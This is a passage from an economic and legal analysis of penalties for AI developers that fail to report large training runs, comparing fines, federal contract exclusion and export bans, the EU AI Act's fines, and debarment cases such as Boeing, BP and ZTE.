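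These shares set an upper limit on what an export penalty could cost, since a ban on exporting Google's AI models would not stop the company from selling advertisements in France. The shares also change slowly as a company grows. Google earned about 57 per cent of its $66 billion revenue abroad in 2014, and about 51 per cent of its $350 billion revenue in 2024. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the cost of a ban on foreign sales will grow roughly in proportion to their revenue.

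Federal revenue is harder to find, because none of the six companies seems to publish it. American accounting rules require a public company to disclose any customer that provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. Microsoft and Alphabet have reported no customer that large. Anthropic also reported none in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The federal government therefore probably provides less than 10 per cent of revenue at each of these three companies, though agencies often buy through resellers, and those purchases may not count as sales to the government.

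The true figures may be much lower. The Defense Department's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, has a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028. If Microsoft won all of it, it would bring in about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue in its 2025 financial year, although Microsoft has many other federal contracts. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to sell federal agencies a year's access to their products for $1. They presumably hoped to win larger contracts later, but the exclusion formula leaves out such potential contracts.

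### Customers who leave on their own

Knock-on losses could be far larger than lost federal sales, because developers increasingly sell through companies that have government contracts. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that the three cloud companies brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. At the third-quarter rate, they would bring in about $33 billion a year. Anthropic has also committed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from them over the coming years.

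Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Defense Department. If Hegseth's February order to contractors had survived and officials had enforced it literally, each of them might have had to choose between doing business with the military and with Anthropic. As Anthropic grew, its direct exposure to the government became trivial, while its indirect exposure rose to about half its revenue and much of its computing. A penalty that reached these partners would scale with the company's size better than any fine in the FRONTIER Act, but it would be far out of proportion to a missing report.

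The narrower designation that remains in force still gives customers a reason to leave. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that federal contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption until the company wins its case. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of how large the losses would be.

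Anthropic's results suggest modest losses so far. Its revenue rose by about 144 per cent in the second quarter, which included most of the June shutdown, according to Sacra. Growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to complaints about the company's models and stronger competition, not to the government. In November, with the designation still in force, investors paid $83 a share, more than the company had expected. They may have believed that the courts would eventually lift the designation, so the share price does not show how much a permanent exclusion would cost.

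### The three firms compared

Suppose Cloud Firm B earns $32 billion of its $80 billion annual revenue abroad, and Start-up C earned $10 million in the past year. Suppose also that each exclusion lasts one year and stops all the sales it covers. The table gives each firm's loss under six penalties, with the share of its annual revenue in brackets.

| Penalty | Developer A | Cloud Firm B | Start-up C |
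|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million (0.003%) | $1 million (0.001%) | $1 million (10%) |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million (1.2%) | $365 million (0.5%) | $365 million (3,650%) |
| Three per cent of annual revenue | $900 million (3%) | $2.4 billion (3%) | $300,000 (3%) |
| No federal sales | $150 million (0.5%) | $6 billion (7.5%) | Nothing |
| No federal sales, and a tenth of other American sales lost | $1.2 billion (4%) | $7.8 billion (9.8%) | $500,000 (5%) |
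| No foreign sales | $4.5 billion (15%) | $16 billion (20%) | Nothing |

Developer A would rather lose its federal customers for a year than pay the daily fine. Cloud Firm B would much rather pay the fine, because losing its federal customers would cost it 16 times as much. This gap comes from the large share of Cloud Firm B's revenue that federal agencies provide, not from its size. If that share were only 1 per cent, the firm would lose $400 million, about what it would pay in daily fines. Its 15 per cent share is probably higher than that of any of the real cloud companies.

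Developer A gains $205 million by not reporting, so if it has a one-in-four chance of being punished, a penalty must cost it $820 million to deter it. Three of the six penalties would cost more than that: the percentage fine, the loss of both private and federal customers, and the ban on foreign sales. Losing federal sales for a year would cost $150 million, too little to deter the firm even if punishment were certain. Losing them for three years would cost $450 million, which would deter the firm only if it saw at least a 46 per cent chance of punishment. An actual debarment would cost less than losing all federal sales for the same period, since agencies can let existing contracts run.

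Cloud Firm B is much easier to deter with exclusion. If not reporting were worth the same $205 million to it, a 3.5 per cent chance of losing its federal sales for a year would be enough to deter it.

None of the six works well on Start-up C. It has no federal or foreign customers to lose, and 3 per cent of its revenue is less than an engineer's salary. The daily fine can't take more than the company owns, so if Start-up C had $50 million in the bank, a $365 million fine would deter it no more than a $50 million fine. Its owners might reasonably risk not reporting, because a successful model could make them rich and, if they were caught, they would lose a company that might have failed anyway.

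Spending would be a better base than revenue for a fine on such a firm because it better reflects the scale of the firm's AI work. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act already counts what a firm pays for training, even if its accountants spread the cost over later years. Three per cent of the $1.2 billion Start-up C has spent would be $36 million, though the firm might not have that much left.

### Europe's percentage fine and market ban

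The European Union's AI Act has a turnover-based fine and a power to take a model off the market. It also requires developers to report large training runs, which American law does not. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model that meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", or of learning that a model will meet it, so the duty can begin before a run has finished. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Act covers models that developers place on the European market, so Start-up C would have no duty under it.

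Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, giving the Commission false or incomplete information, and refusing to let it evaluate a model. The Commission must let the developer respond first and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Act's timetable, this power began on August 2, 2026.

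The €15 million alternative covers firms such as Start-up C, whose revenue is tiny compared with what they have spent. It raises the maximum fine but sets no minimum, so the Commission could still impose a smaller one.

The Commission's maximum fine is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a fast-growing company. If the Commission had fined Anthropic in November 2026, the ceiling would have been 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. That is about 0.2 per cent of its current annual rate, and well under half of what the FRONTIER Act's daily fine would total over a year. A ceiling based on the most recent twelve months would follow growth much better. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and revenue per employee of more than $6.6 million over the year to September, which implies about $35 billion in total revenue and a ceiling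 of more than $1 billion. The gap between the two ceilings would narrow if the company's growth slowed, and the previous year's revenue would give the higher ceiling if revenue fell.

Article 93 gives the Commission a form of exclusion, because it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask the developer to comply with certain duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. Before making any of these requests, it can hold talks with the developer and turn any promises the developer offers into legally binding commitments. The agreement that ended the June controls on Anthropic's models came about in much the same way, although no statute set out the process.

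The exclusion formula applies here too. Suppose Developer A earns $3 billion a year in the EU, a third of it from the model it trained in secret. Withdrawing that model would cost the firm $500 million a year, less than the $900 million maximum fine. Many customers would probably switch to its older models, which would reduce the loss further. Withdrawing every model it sells in Europe would cost $1.5 billion a year, but the Commission would need a reason for acting against each one.

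The Commission probably could not withdraw a model simply because its developer had failed to notify it. Article 93 mentions the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as technical documentation and a representative in the EU, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. Article 93 gives no specific ground for withdrawal, only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would have a much better case if the developer also refused to let it evaluate the model. A developer that ignored a withdrawal request could then be fined under Article 101. The FRONTIER Act does not link its fines to debarment or export controls in this way.

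### Can a large firm just pay?

Critics of fines often say that large companies treat them as a cost of doing business. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue the year before, over its handling of users' data. Its share price rose on the day the news broke, evidently because investors had feared worse.

A fine may even make the offence seem acceptable. In an experiment published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, six of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled, and did not fall after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as rude and started thinking of it as a service they could buy. An executive could likewise see a daily fine as the price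 of a year's secrecy. But the fines in Haifa were trivial, and parents are not regulated companies, so the experiment supports this worry but does not prove it.

Fines are harder to pass on to customers than critics suggest. If Developer A raised its prices to recover a $365 million fine, rivals that had not been fined could undercut it, so its shareholders would bear most of the cost. A company could pass on the fine only if its customers had no good alternative or if every developer was paying similar fines.

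This objection applies to exclusion too, because a firm can treat lost contracts as a cost of staying silent. By the arithmetic above, a year's secrecy would cost Developer A less in lost federal business than in fines. The advantage of exclusion is that its full cost is uncertain. A company can look up the maximum fine before it decides to stay silent, but it cannot know how many private customers will leave after the government does. That uncertainty may worry a cautious executive, but an optimistic one will assume that the customers will stay.

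The FRONTIER Act also allows injunctions, which more directly keep a company from paying indefinitely for secrecy. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can raise the penalty until it complies or hold its executives personally responsible.

### A ban that outweighs the offence

The opposite objection applies to export bans. Suppose Developer A's engineers miscounted a training run and missed a filing deadline. A year without foreign sales would cost the firm $4.5 billion, five times the maximum European fine for a deliberate breach. The loss would be $15 billion if the year's ban forced Developer A to switch off all its models for everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June.

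Customers would suffer too. ITPro reports a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47 per cent said their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Zapier benefits from this fear because it sells tools that connect many suppliers' products, but June showed that the risk is real. A fine avoids this harm because the money goes to the Treasury and customers keep the product. Becker therefore favoured fines wherever the offender could pay them.

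The Constitution bans fines that are far out of proportion to the offence. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without filing the report that federal law required for sums over $10,000. The government sought to keep all of it, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held that this would be an excessive fine, because the money was lawful and his only crime was failing to report it. A developer facing a huge fine for a missing report could cite this case, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies.

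Colorado's highest court decided in 2019 that the constitutional ban on excessive fines protects companies. The case involved a motel that faced daily fines totalling $841,200 because its workers' compensation insurance had lapsed. But the court told judges to compare each day's fine, not the total, with the offence. That approach would make it easier for the government to defend a fine of $1 million a day.

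These limits apply to payments. A firm that loses its export rights pays the government nothing, so it probably could not use the ban on excessive fines. It would have to rely on export law, under which courts have little power to review BIS's decisions. The harshest penalty is therefore the hardest to challenge in court, while the one that could cost Developer A the least is the easiest.

Congress or BIS could deal with much of this by limiting the length of the ban. By the figures above, a ban on foreign sales would cost Developer A about $220 million in 18 days, the length of the June controls, and about as much as the 3 per cent fine in 73 days. Some customers would not return, so the loss would be greater. A ban could also apply only to the model from the hidden run, which would spare customers who use the firm's other models and tie the penalty more closely to the offence.

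Restrictions on chip exports would be harder to keep in proportion, because their costs do not show up as lost sales. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that future chip controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers" (quoted in IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). A developer that could not use a foreign site might pay more for computing for many years after it had filed its report.

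### The contractor in the middle

Exclusion from federal contracts can hurt a medium-sized company far more than a very large one. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, earned about $1.2 billion of its $2.9 billion revenue in 2024 from the United States government. Assuming a 50 per cent margin, a year without those sales would have cost it $600 million, which is about 21 per cent of its revenue and nearly twice its operating profit that year. For Developer A, which has ten times the revenue, a year's exclusion would cost half of one per cent of revenue.

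The formula understates the damage when exposure is very high. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton gets about 98 per cent of its revenue from the federal government. Under the formula, excluding it would cost only its profit margin, because it could stop paying the staff who did the work. But those staff would leave for competitors within months, and the firm might not survive until the exclusion ended.

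Neither company is a leading developer of frontier models, but a reporting rule such as S. 5601, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, could still apply to them if they built on a large developer's model. A contractor that failed to report because the developer had withheld information might lose most of its business, while the developer would lose one reseller. Developer A would have little reason to provide the information if the contractor's business was worth only a few million dollars a year.

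The same problem would arise if a medium-sized defence company trained a model just above 10^26 operations for military customers. It would have every reason to report, and exclusion would probably deter it better than any fine in the FRONTIER Act. But exclusion would threaten the company's survival for an omission that would cost a much larger developer less than one per cent of its revenue. Exempting small contracts would not help, because the company's contracts would be large. The exclusion would have to be short, or end when the company filed, to keep the penalty close to what the larger firm would pay.

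## Are large firms spared exclusion in practice?

The threat of exclusion deters a developer only if its executives expect officials to carry it out. Federal agencies issued about a thousand debarments in fiscal 2023, but few of the firms they exclude are large. When agencies have acted against a very large company, they have tended to exclude only part of it, make exceptions, or end the exclusion early in return for a settlement. Most of the evidence comes from defence contracting, where the government also depends on a small number of suppliers.

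### How investors reacted to fraud cases

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, studied publicly traded companies that faced fraud cases over military contracts. They compared the change in each company's share price with the stock market's when news of the case came out. The difference is an estimate of what investors expected the case to cost the company, including fines, lost contracts and damage to its reputation.

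Share prices fell on average, but less for the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors. After an indictment or suspension, smaller contractors also lost government revenue, while the largest had no similar loss. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that influential contractors receive light penalties.

A place in the top 100 is only a rough measure of influence. Large companies have many divisions, so a fraud in one would reduce the share price by a smaller percentage even if officials treated every firm alike. The revenue finding is stronger evidence, although the suspension of one division might also be hard to see in a large company's total revenue. For an executive deciding whether to hide a training run, the fact that big contractors kept their government business matters more than the reason.

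No newer study seems to repeat this comparison. A related study, Wang (2013), *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors’ Excessive Profits*, compared the return on assets of 96 of the Pentagon's 500 largest contractors in 2008 with that of a similar company in the same industry as each contractor. The contractors had higher returns, but the gap was smaller for those with former government officials, military officers or members of Congress on their boards. Wang suggests that such directors may keep a company from seeking excessive profits.

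This casts some doubt on the idea that political connections are simply a way to exploit the government. But a well-connected company could earn modest profits and still escape punishment. Wang also describes a more relevant 2012 study by Maria Correia, which found that among firms with irregular accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission was less likely to investigate those with political connections, and the connected firms it did investigate paid lower penalties on average.

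### Who is on the list?

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee reports to Congress on how often agencies exclude people and firms, but its reports run late. In July 2026, its *Reporting* page still listed fiscal 2023 as the newest year. Other counts are more recent, but they measure different things.

| Source | Period | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | Fiscal 2023 | 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments, 1,009 debarments | Actions by 24 large departments and agencies; one firm can count three times |
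| Robbins and Nguyen | Fiscal 2025 | 258 exclusions | Each excluded person or firm once, at selected agencies |
| Inspectors general | Fiscal 2025 | 3,804 suspensions or debarments | Results that inspectors general credit to their own work |

The committee's figures do not separate companies from individuals or large companies from small ones, but they show that some agencies have little experience with exclusion. The Commerce Department, which would receive developers' reports under the FRONTIER Act, made two suspensions and two debarments in fiscal 2023, while the Defense Department made 211 debarments. Agencies also signed 47 administrative agreements.

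Robbins and Nguyen (2025), former debarring officials at the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found in *Suspension And Debarment* that agencies continued to exclude small American firms far more often than large ones. They generally counted a firm as small if public sources showed fewer than 100 employees or less than $10 million in annual revenue, and acknowledged that this involved judgement. Robbins (2025), summarising the same study, reports that the total had fallen from 415 the year before and was the lowest in ten years. The study's main figures leave out the Department of Homeland Security, where exclusions rose slightly. The previous year's edition, Jenner & Block's *Suspension and Debarment FY 2024 by the Numbers*, shows a sharp fall in exclusions of individuals but only a small decline in those of firms. The inspectors general's much larger total, from CIGIE's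 *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, is not comparable with either of the others.

Small firms would make up most of any exclusion list even if officials were fair, because most government contractors are small. The test of present responsibility also favours large companies. A company with 50,000 employees can dismiss the managers who committed a fraud and show that the rest of the firm is honest, but a company with ten employees cannot do this if the owner forged the invoices.

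Large companies can also afford to negotiate before an agency acts. Robbins and Nguyen say that officials now often talk with companies before issuing any notice, and that companies use these talks to describe improvements in their ethics programmes. They think this is good for the government, but warn that officials could exclude one firm immediately while inviting a similar firm to explain itself. Both now work at law firms, so they may see these private talks more favourably than an outsider would.

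*Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), examined 43 of the largest contractors, which together received over 45 per cent of federal contract dollars in fiscal 1999. Between 1990 and 2002, agencies suspended or debarred only one of them, for five days. Agencies did have cases to consider, because POGO collected criminal, civil and administrative findings against these companies. However, it also included allegations and liability for cleaning up polluted sites, which often has nothing to do with honesty.

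A Pentagon report on contractor fraud from 2013 to 2017 named nine firms that had been suspended or debarred but did not identify the other defendants, according to FAS's *Defense Contracting Fraud*. The equivalent 2011 report listed dozens of firms with criminal convictions. Without the other defendants' names, nobody can calculate from the newer report what share of the large offenders lost their eligibility for contracts.

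### The argument that some firms are "too big to debar"

*FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) gave the problem its best-known name. The paper is about the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, but its argument applies to any offence that is profitable and hard to detect. A fine is small compared with the contracts a company can win, and the company is unlikely to have to pay it. Losing all new government contracts would be much worse, but agencies depend on a few large suppliers, so officials rarely impose this penalty on them, and the suppliers know it.

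Stevenson and Wagoner's main example is BAE Systems, a British defence company. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty to making false statements to the United States government and paid a fine of about $400 million. Federal agencies awarded it $6.6 billion in contracts in fiscal 2010. Stevenson and Wagoner say that prosecutors avoided a bribery charge because a conviction would have automatically banned BAE from public contracts in the European Union. Prosecutors also told the courts in the Siemens and Daimler cases that they had considered the risk of exclusion.

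The BAE example is weaker than it first appears. Part of fiscal 2010 came before the guilty plea. The Justice Department also said that BAE's American subsidiary had taken no part in the crimes, so officials had some reason to keep buying from it. Stevenson and Wagoner claim that a false-statements conviction gave agencies no power to debar BAE, but the purchasing rules they quote list false statements as a cause for debarment. Agencies could have opened a case and chose not to, which supports Stevenson and Wagoner's broader point that large firms are spared exclusion, but not their legal claim.

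The episode shows that prosecutors can spare a company from exclusion before a debarring official sees the case. If a reporting law made exclusion automatic for a particular offence, the Justice Department could charge a large developer with a different one or settle without an admission.

In 2010 the House passed a bill requiring agencies to propose debarment for any company that violated the bribery law, unless the agency head waived the requirement, but the Senate never voted on it. The Justice Department opposed mandatory debarment, arguing that it would make companies less willing to report their own violations. Stevenson and Wagoner expect it to make them more willing, because a company that fears debarment will confess in the hope of leniency.

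Both predictions could be right, depending on how the law treats a developer that confesses. If exclusion follows automatically from the offence, a developer that discovers an unreported training run has a reason to keep quiet. If officials can spare developers that come forward, it has a reason to report the run late rather than not at all. This matters more for a reporting law than for a bribery law, because the government's main aim in a reporting law is to get the report.

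Sheppard Mullin's *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, a law firm's reply to the proposal, objects that debarment is forward-looking and should not be used to "boost" penalties for past crimes. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015) lists increasing the penalty as one of three possible reasons to debar a company. If it were the only reason, Congress could get the same effect by raising fines, and the government would not lose a supplier.

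### What it costs to lose a bidder

Auriol and Søreide (2017), in *An Economic Analysis of Debarment*, built a mathematical model to find out when debarment prevents corruption. Several firms compete for a series of government contracts, and their costs vary randomly from one contract to the next. With N equally matched bidders, the government expects to pay

2Q ÷ (N + 1)

where Q is the amount it buys. The formula leaves out costs that all the firms share, so real prices would change by smaller percentages than those in the table.

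| Bidders before exclusion | Bidders after | Rise in the expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |

Excluding a dishonest supplier also leaves fewer bidders, who can agree on prices more easily. This could help them overcharge the agency.

In the model, a firm can bribe an official to give it a contract without competition, and if the government catches the firm, it loses all future contracts. The firm stays honest only if it cares enough about future profits. The smallest value it must place on next period's profit, as a share of this period's, is

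A ÷ (A + B), where A = N(N + 1) − 2 and B = c × (2v + (N + 1)g)

Here c is the chance of detection, v is how often an opportunity for bribery arises, and g is the volume of the firm's other government business compared with the corrupt contracts. Suppose c is one in four, and v and g are both one half. With ten bidders, the firm must value next period's profit at 98.5 per cent or more of this period's for bribery not to be worthwhile. The threshold is 95 per cent with four bidders and 86 per cent with two. A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent would therefore pay the bribe in a market of four or ten bidders, but not in a market of two.

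In the model, debarment deters bribery better when there are few bidders, for two reasons. The first is that each firm expects to win more of the future contracts and so has more to lose, which should also hold for AI developers. The second is that a bribe is worth less to a firm with only one rival, because the firm would often have won the contract anyway. This does not apply to hiding a training run, because the gain comes mostly from private sales and does not depend on how many firms bid for government work.

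When bidders are few, the threat of exclusion frightens firms most, but the government also loses most by carrying it out, so officials are reluctant to do so. Auriol and Søreide found that governments often make exemptions, so the rules apply mainly to weaker firms. They cite a 2014 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment. In Brazil, a cartel of construction companies had bribed its way into contracts with Petrobras, the national oil company. The rules required the government to exclude all of them, but it needed roads and buildings and had to make exceptions.

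Courts can have the same reluctance. A Norwegian court found that employees of the engineering firm Norconsult had paid bribes in Tanzania, but did not hold the company criminally liable, partly because it could have lost public contracts in Norway if convicted.

To reduce this problem, Auriol and Søreide would move the power to exclude from purchasing agencies to competition authorities. The officials deciding the case would then not need the supplier's product, though departments that did might still put pressure on them. Auriol and Søreide would also punish only the firm that benefited from a cartel, or its ringleader, so that the government still had someone to buy from.

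The model is less informative about replacement suppliers. If a firm depends on government contracts, exclusion may bankrupt it and leave room for a newcomer. A large AI developer would survive on its private sales and return when the ban ended. A newcomer would need billions of dollars to train a comparable AI model, and would be unlikely to spend that much to supply the government for only a few years.

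### Does exclusion change behaviour?

There is little evidence that excluding a company makes it, or its competitors, behave better. Auriol and Søreide found no empirical research to support the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's claim that debarment is an effective tool against corruption. Fines do not have a much better record. In 511 cases of fraud against the Defense Department between 1995 and 2018, which brought $13.5 billion in fines, the size of the fines had little or no relationship to later fraud by contractors.

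The harm to employees is better documented. In a 2023 study, the economist Christiane Szerman found that Brazilian companies barred from public contracts cut many jobs and were more likely to close, and that their workers' earnings fell. Most of those workers had presumably done nothing wrong. The effect would probably be smaller at a leading AI developer, whose engineers could easily find other jobs and whose private customers would keep it in business, but it could be severe at a defence contractor that built its products on the developer's model.

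### Boeing, 2003 to 2005

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that built and sold rockets. Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its rival Lockheed Martin while the two were competing for satellite launches. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed Martin.

The suspension lasted about 20 months, far longer than the five days POGO recorded. But it did not cover Boeing's aircraft, missile or other businesses, and the Air Force made exceptions for launches it needed from the suspended units. The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005, after Boeing agreed to reforms and outside oversight. In 2006, Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and another about its hiring of an Air Force official.

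The Air Force could punish Boeing's rocket units partly because Lockheed Martin could take over the launches. Two months after the suspension ended, the two companies announced that they would combine their government launch businesses, and for years afterwards the Pentagon had only one launch supplier for its largest satellites. Excluding that supplier for a similar offence would have been much harder. Boeing as a whole lost little of its importance. Wang's figures put its defence contracts in 2008 at $21.8 billion, the third-highest total of any company.

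### BP, 2012 to 2014

On November 28, 2012, the EPA suspended the oil company BP from new federal contracts because of its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers and spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Two weeks earlier, BP had agreed to pay $4 billion and plead guilty to several crimes, including obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was flowing. The case involved withholding information about a dangerous accident, which is close to what an AI reporting law would forbid.

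The EPA's suspension of BP, which had revenue of about $375 billion in 2012, is good evidence that size alone does not make a company immune from exclusion. But BP's federal sales, mostly military fuel, were well under 1 per cent of its revenue, and the suspension left its existing contracts and several hundred oil leases in the Gulf in place. BP mainly lost the chance to bid for new leases.

BP still sued over the suspension in August 2013, and the British government supported the company in court. In March 2014 the EPA lifted the suspension in return for a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and outside monitoring. Less than a week later, BP was the highest bidder for 24 new Gulf leases, offering about $42 million in total.

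The government could easily do without new business with BP for 15 months because other oil companies could supply fuel and bid for leases. An agency would find it harder to do without a developer whose model was built into its software.

### ZTE, 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. It agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion and to discipline the employees responsible. BIS suspended a seven-year denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

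In April 2018 BIS activated the order, after finding that ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined 35 employees when it had paid them bonuses. The order cut ZTE off from American chips and software, and on May 9 the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had stopped. The case is the closest precedent for using an export ban against a large technology company that gives false information to the government.

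American suppliers suffered too. Shares in Acacia Communications, an optical parts maker that had received about 30 per cent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, fell by more than a third in a day.

President Trump intervened within a week of ZTE's announcement, writing that there were "too many jobs in China lost". In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. BIS lifted the order on July 13, about three months after activating it. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have restored the ban, but the final version only stopped agencies and their contractors from using certain ZTE equipment.

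ZTE was not spared entirely. It paid more in 2018 than in the original settlement, and reported a loss of more than $1 billion for the first half of the year. The order served as leverage for a stricter agreement, rather than as a seven-year ban that the government intended to complete. An executive who has studied the case might expect a few disastrous weeks and then a settlement. That could be a strong deterrent, though a less certain one than the order's stated length suggests.

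An American developer would probably have more ways to get such an order lifted than ZTE, which depended on a request from China's president during trade talks. The developer could appeal to members of Congress, the cloud companies that resell its models and the thousands of businesses that use them.

### A market with a handful of developers

The Pentagon has tried to avoid depending on one AI company. The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and left out Anthropic. This matches the remedy Stevenson and Wagoner proposed, that the government buy from more companies so that it would be able to exclude one.

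The eight suppliers with agreements are not interchangeable. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so excluding OpenAI could also remove some of what Microsoft offers. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, launches many of the military's satellites, so a company-wide debarment over a hidden training run could interrupt those launches. An official would almost certainly limit the exclusion to the AI business, as the Air Force limited Boeing's suspension to its rocket units.

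Reluctance to exclude large firms also weakens deterrence. Suppose the government has a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden run and excludes a large firm in one out of ten cases it discovers. The overall chance of exclusion is then 2.5 per cent. A year's exclusion would cost Cloud Firm B $6 billion in profit, so its expected loss is $150 million. That would not deter it if it gained $205 million by hiding the run. If officials always excluded the firms they caught, its expected loss would be $1.5 billion.

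Cloud Firm B would also be the hardest firm for officials to exclude, because the agencies that spend $12 billion a year on its services store their data on its computers. Developer A would be easier to replace, but losing its federal sales would cost it much less. The more a firm depends on the government, the more the government tends to depend on it, so the companies that exclusion would hurt most may be the least likely to be excluded.

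One counterexample is Anthropic, which the government excluded in 2026, when it was already one of the largest AI developers. Large defence contractors faced nothing comparable in the 1990s. Other developers can no longer assume that their size or technical lead will protect them.

But Anthropic's exclusion was possible partly because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace it. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude had a similar effect to the exceptions the Air Force made for Boeing. Excluding two of the four developers for hiding training runs would have been much harder.

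Senior officials also had a personal reason to act against Anthropic, which had refused a contract term and criticised the Pentagon in public. A developer that missed a reporting deadline might offend only a small office in the Commerce Department. If that developer were excluded, the Pentagon would lose a supplier, while the Commerce Department would get most of the benefit of enforcing the rule. Anthropic's case therefore shows that officials can exclude a large developer when they want to, but it is weak evidence that they would routinely do so over a missing report.

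Even the Pentagon's determination had limits, since officials later held talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which they apparently saw as harder to replace than the company's other models.

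## What would a workable exclusion clause in a reporting law contain?

Congress could limit officials' discretion over exclusion by specifying in the reporting law which failures lead to it, how long it lasts and who can make exceptions. But a penalty harsh enough to worry Developer A could also discourage it from admitting that it had missed a deadline.

### Which failures should count?

The clause should name the failures that lead to exclusion, because it can be unclear whether general debarment powers cover them. In 1957 a federal appeals court said it was "not clear" whether an agency could debar a contractor for refusing to give records to a congressional committee if no regulation or contract term covered the refusal (the opinion is on Justia). An official using the catch-all ground against Developer A would face the same uncertainty.

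A late report is the weakest reason for exclusion, because officials still get the information and engineers may need time to understand an accident. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers file a first report within seven days and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. An exclusion clause should likewise treat an honest but incomplete first report as meeting the deadline.

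A missing report is more serious than a late one, and it is easy to prove if the law sets regular deadlines. A false report may be worse still, because officials who have a report on file have little reason to look further, but penalizing it as a deliberate falsehood requires proof that the firm knew the truth. The FRONTIER Act bans knowingly false statements only in the transparency report for a new or modified model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that puts false information in its disclosure statement owes $10,000 a day whether or not it knew the information was false. The bill has no specific rule on false incident reports, though lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

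Congress could let an agency decide whether a firm broke the reporting law, or it could require a court judgment before any exclusion, as the pollution laws require a conviction. A judgment gives the firm more protection, but the model might be obsolete before the trial ended, while an agency can act in weeks. The Commerce Department could reasonably decide whether a report is missing, since it only has to check its own files. An accusation that executives hid a training run or lied about it should go to an independent administrative judge, like those who already hear export cases.

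### What must the firm hear first?

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Carmen Gonzalez et al., Appellants, v. Orville L. Freeman et al., Appellees* (Burger, 1964) that the government cannot arbitrarily exclude a firm from contracts, even though nobody has a right to them. An agency needs published rules about what leads to debarment. It must also tell the firm the specific charges, let it present evidence and question witnesses, and make findings based on the record. In this case, the Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal body that sold surplus crops, had suspended an exporter in January 1960 over suspected misuse of inspection certificates. More than two years later, it barred the firm for five years without giving reasons. The court relied on statutes, but warned that any other result would raise serious constitutional questions.

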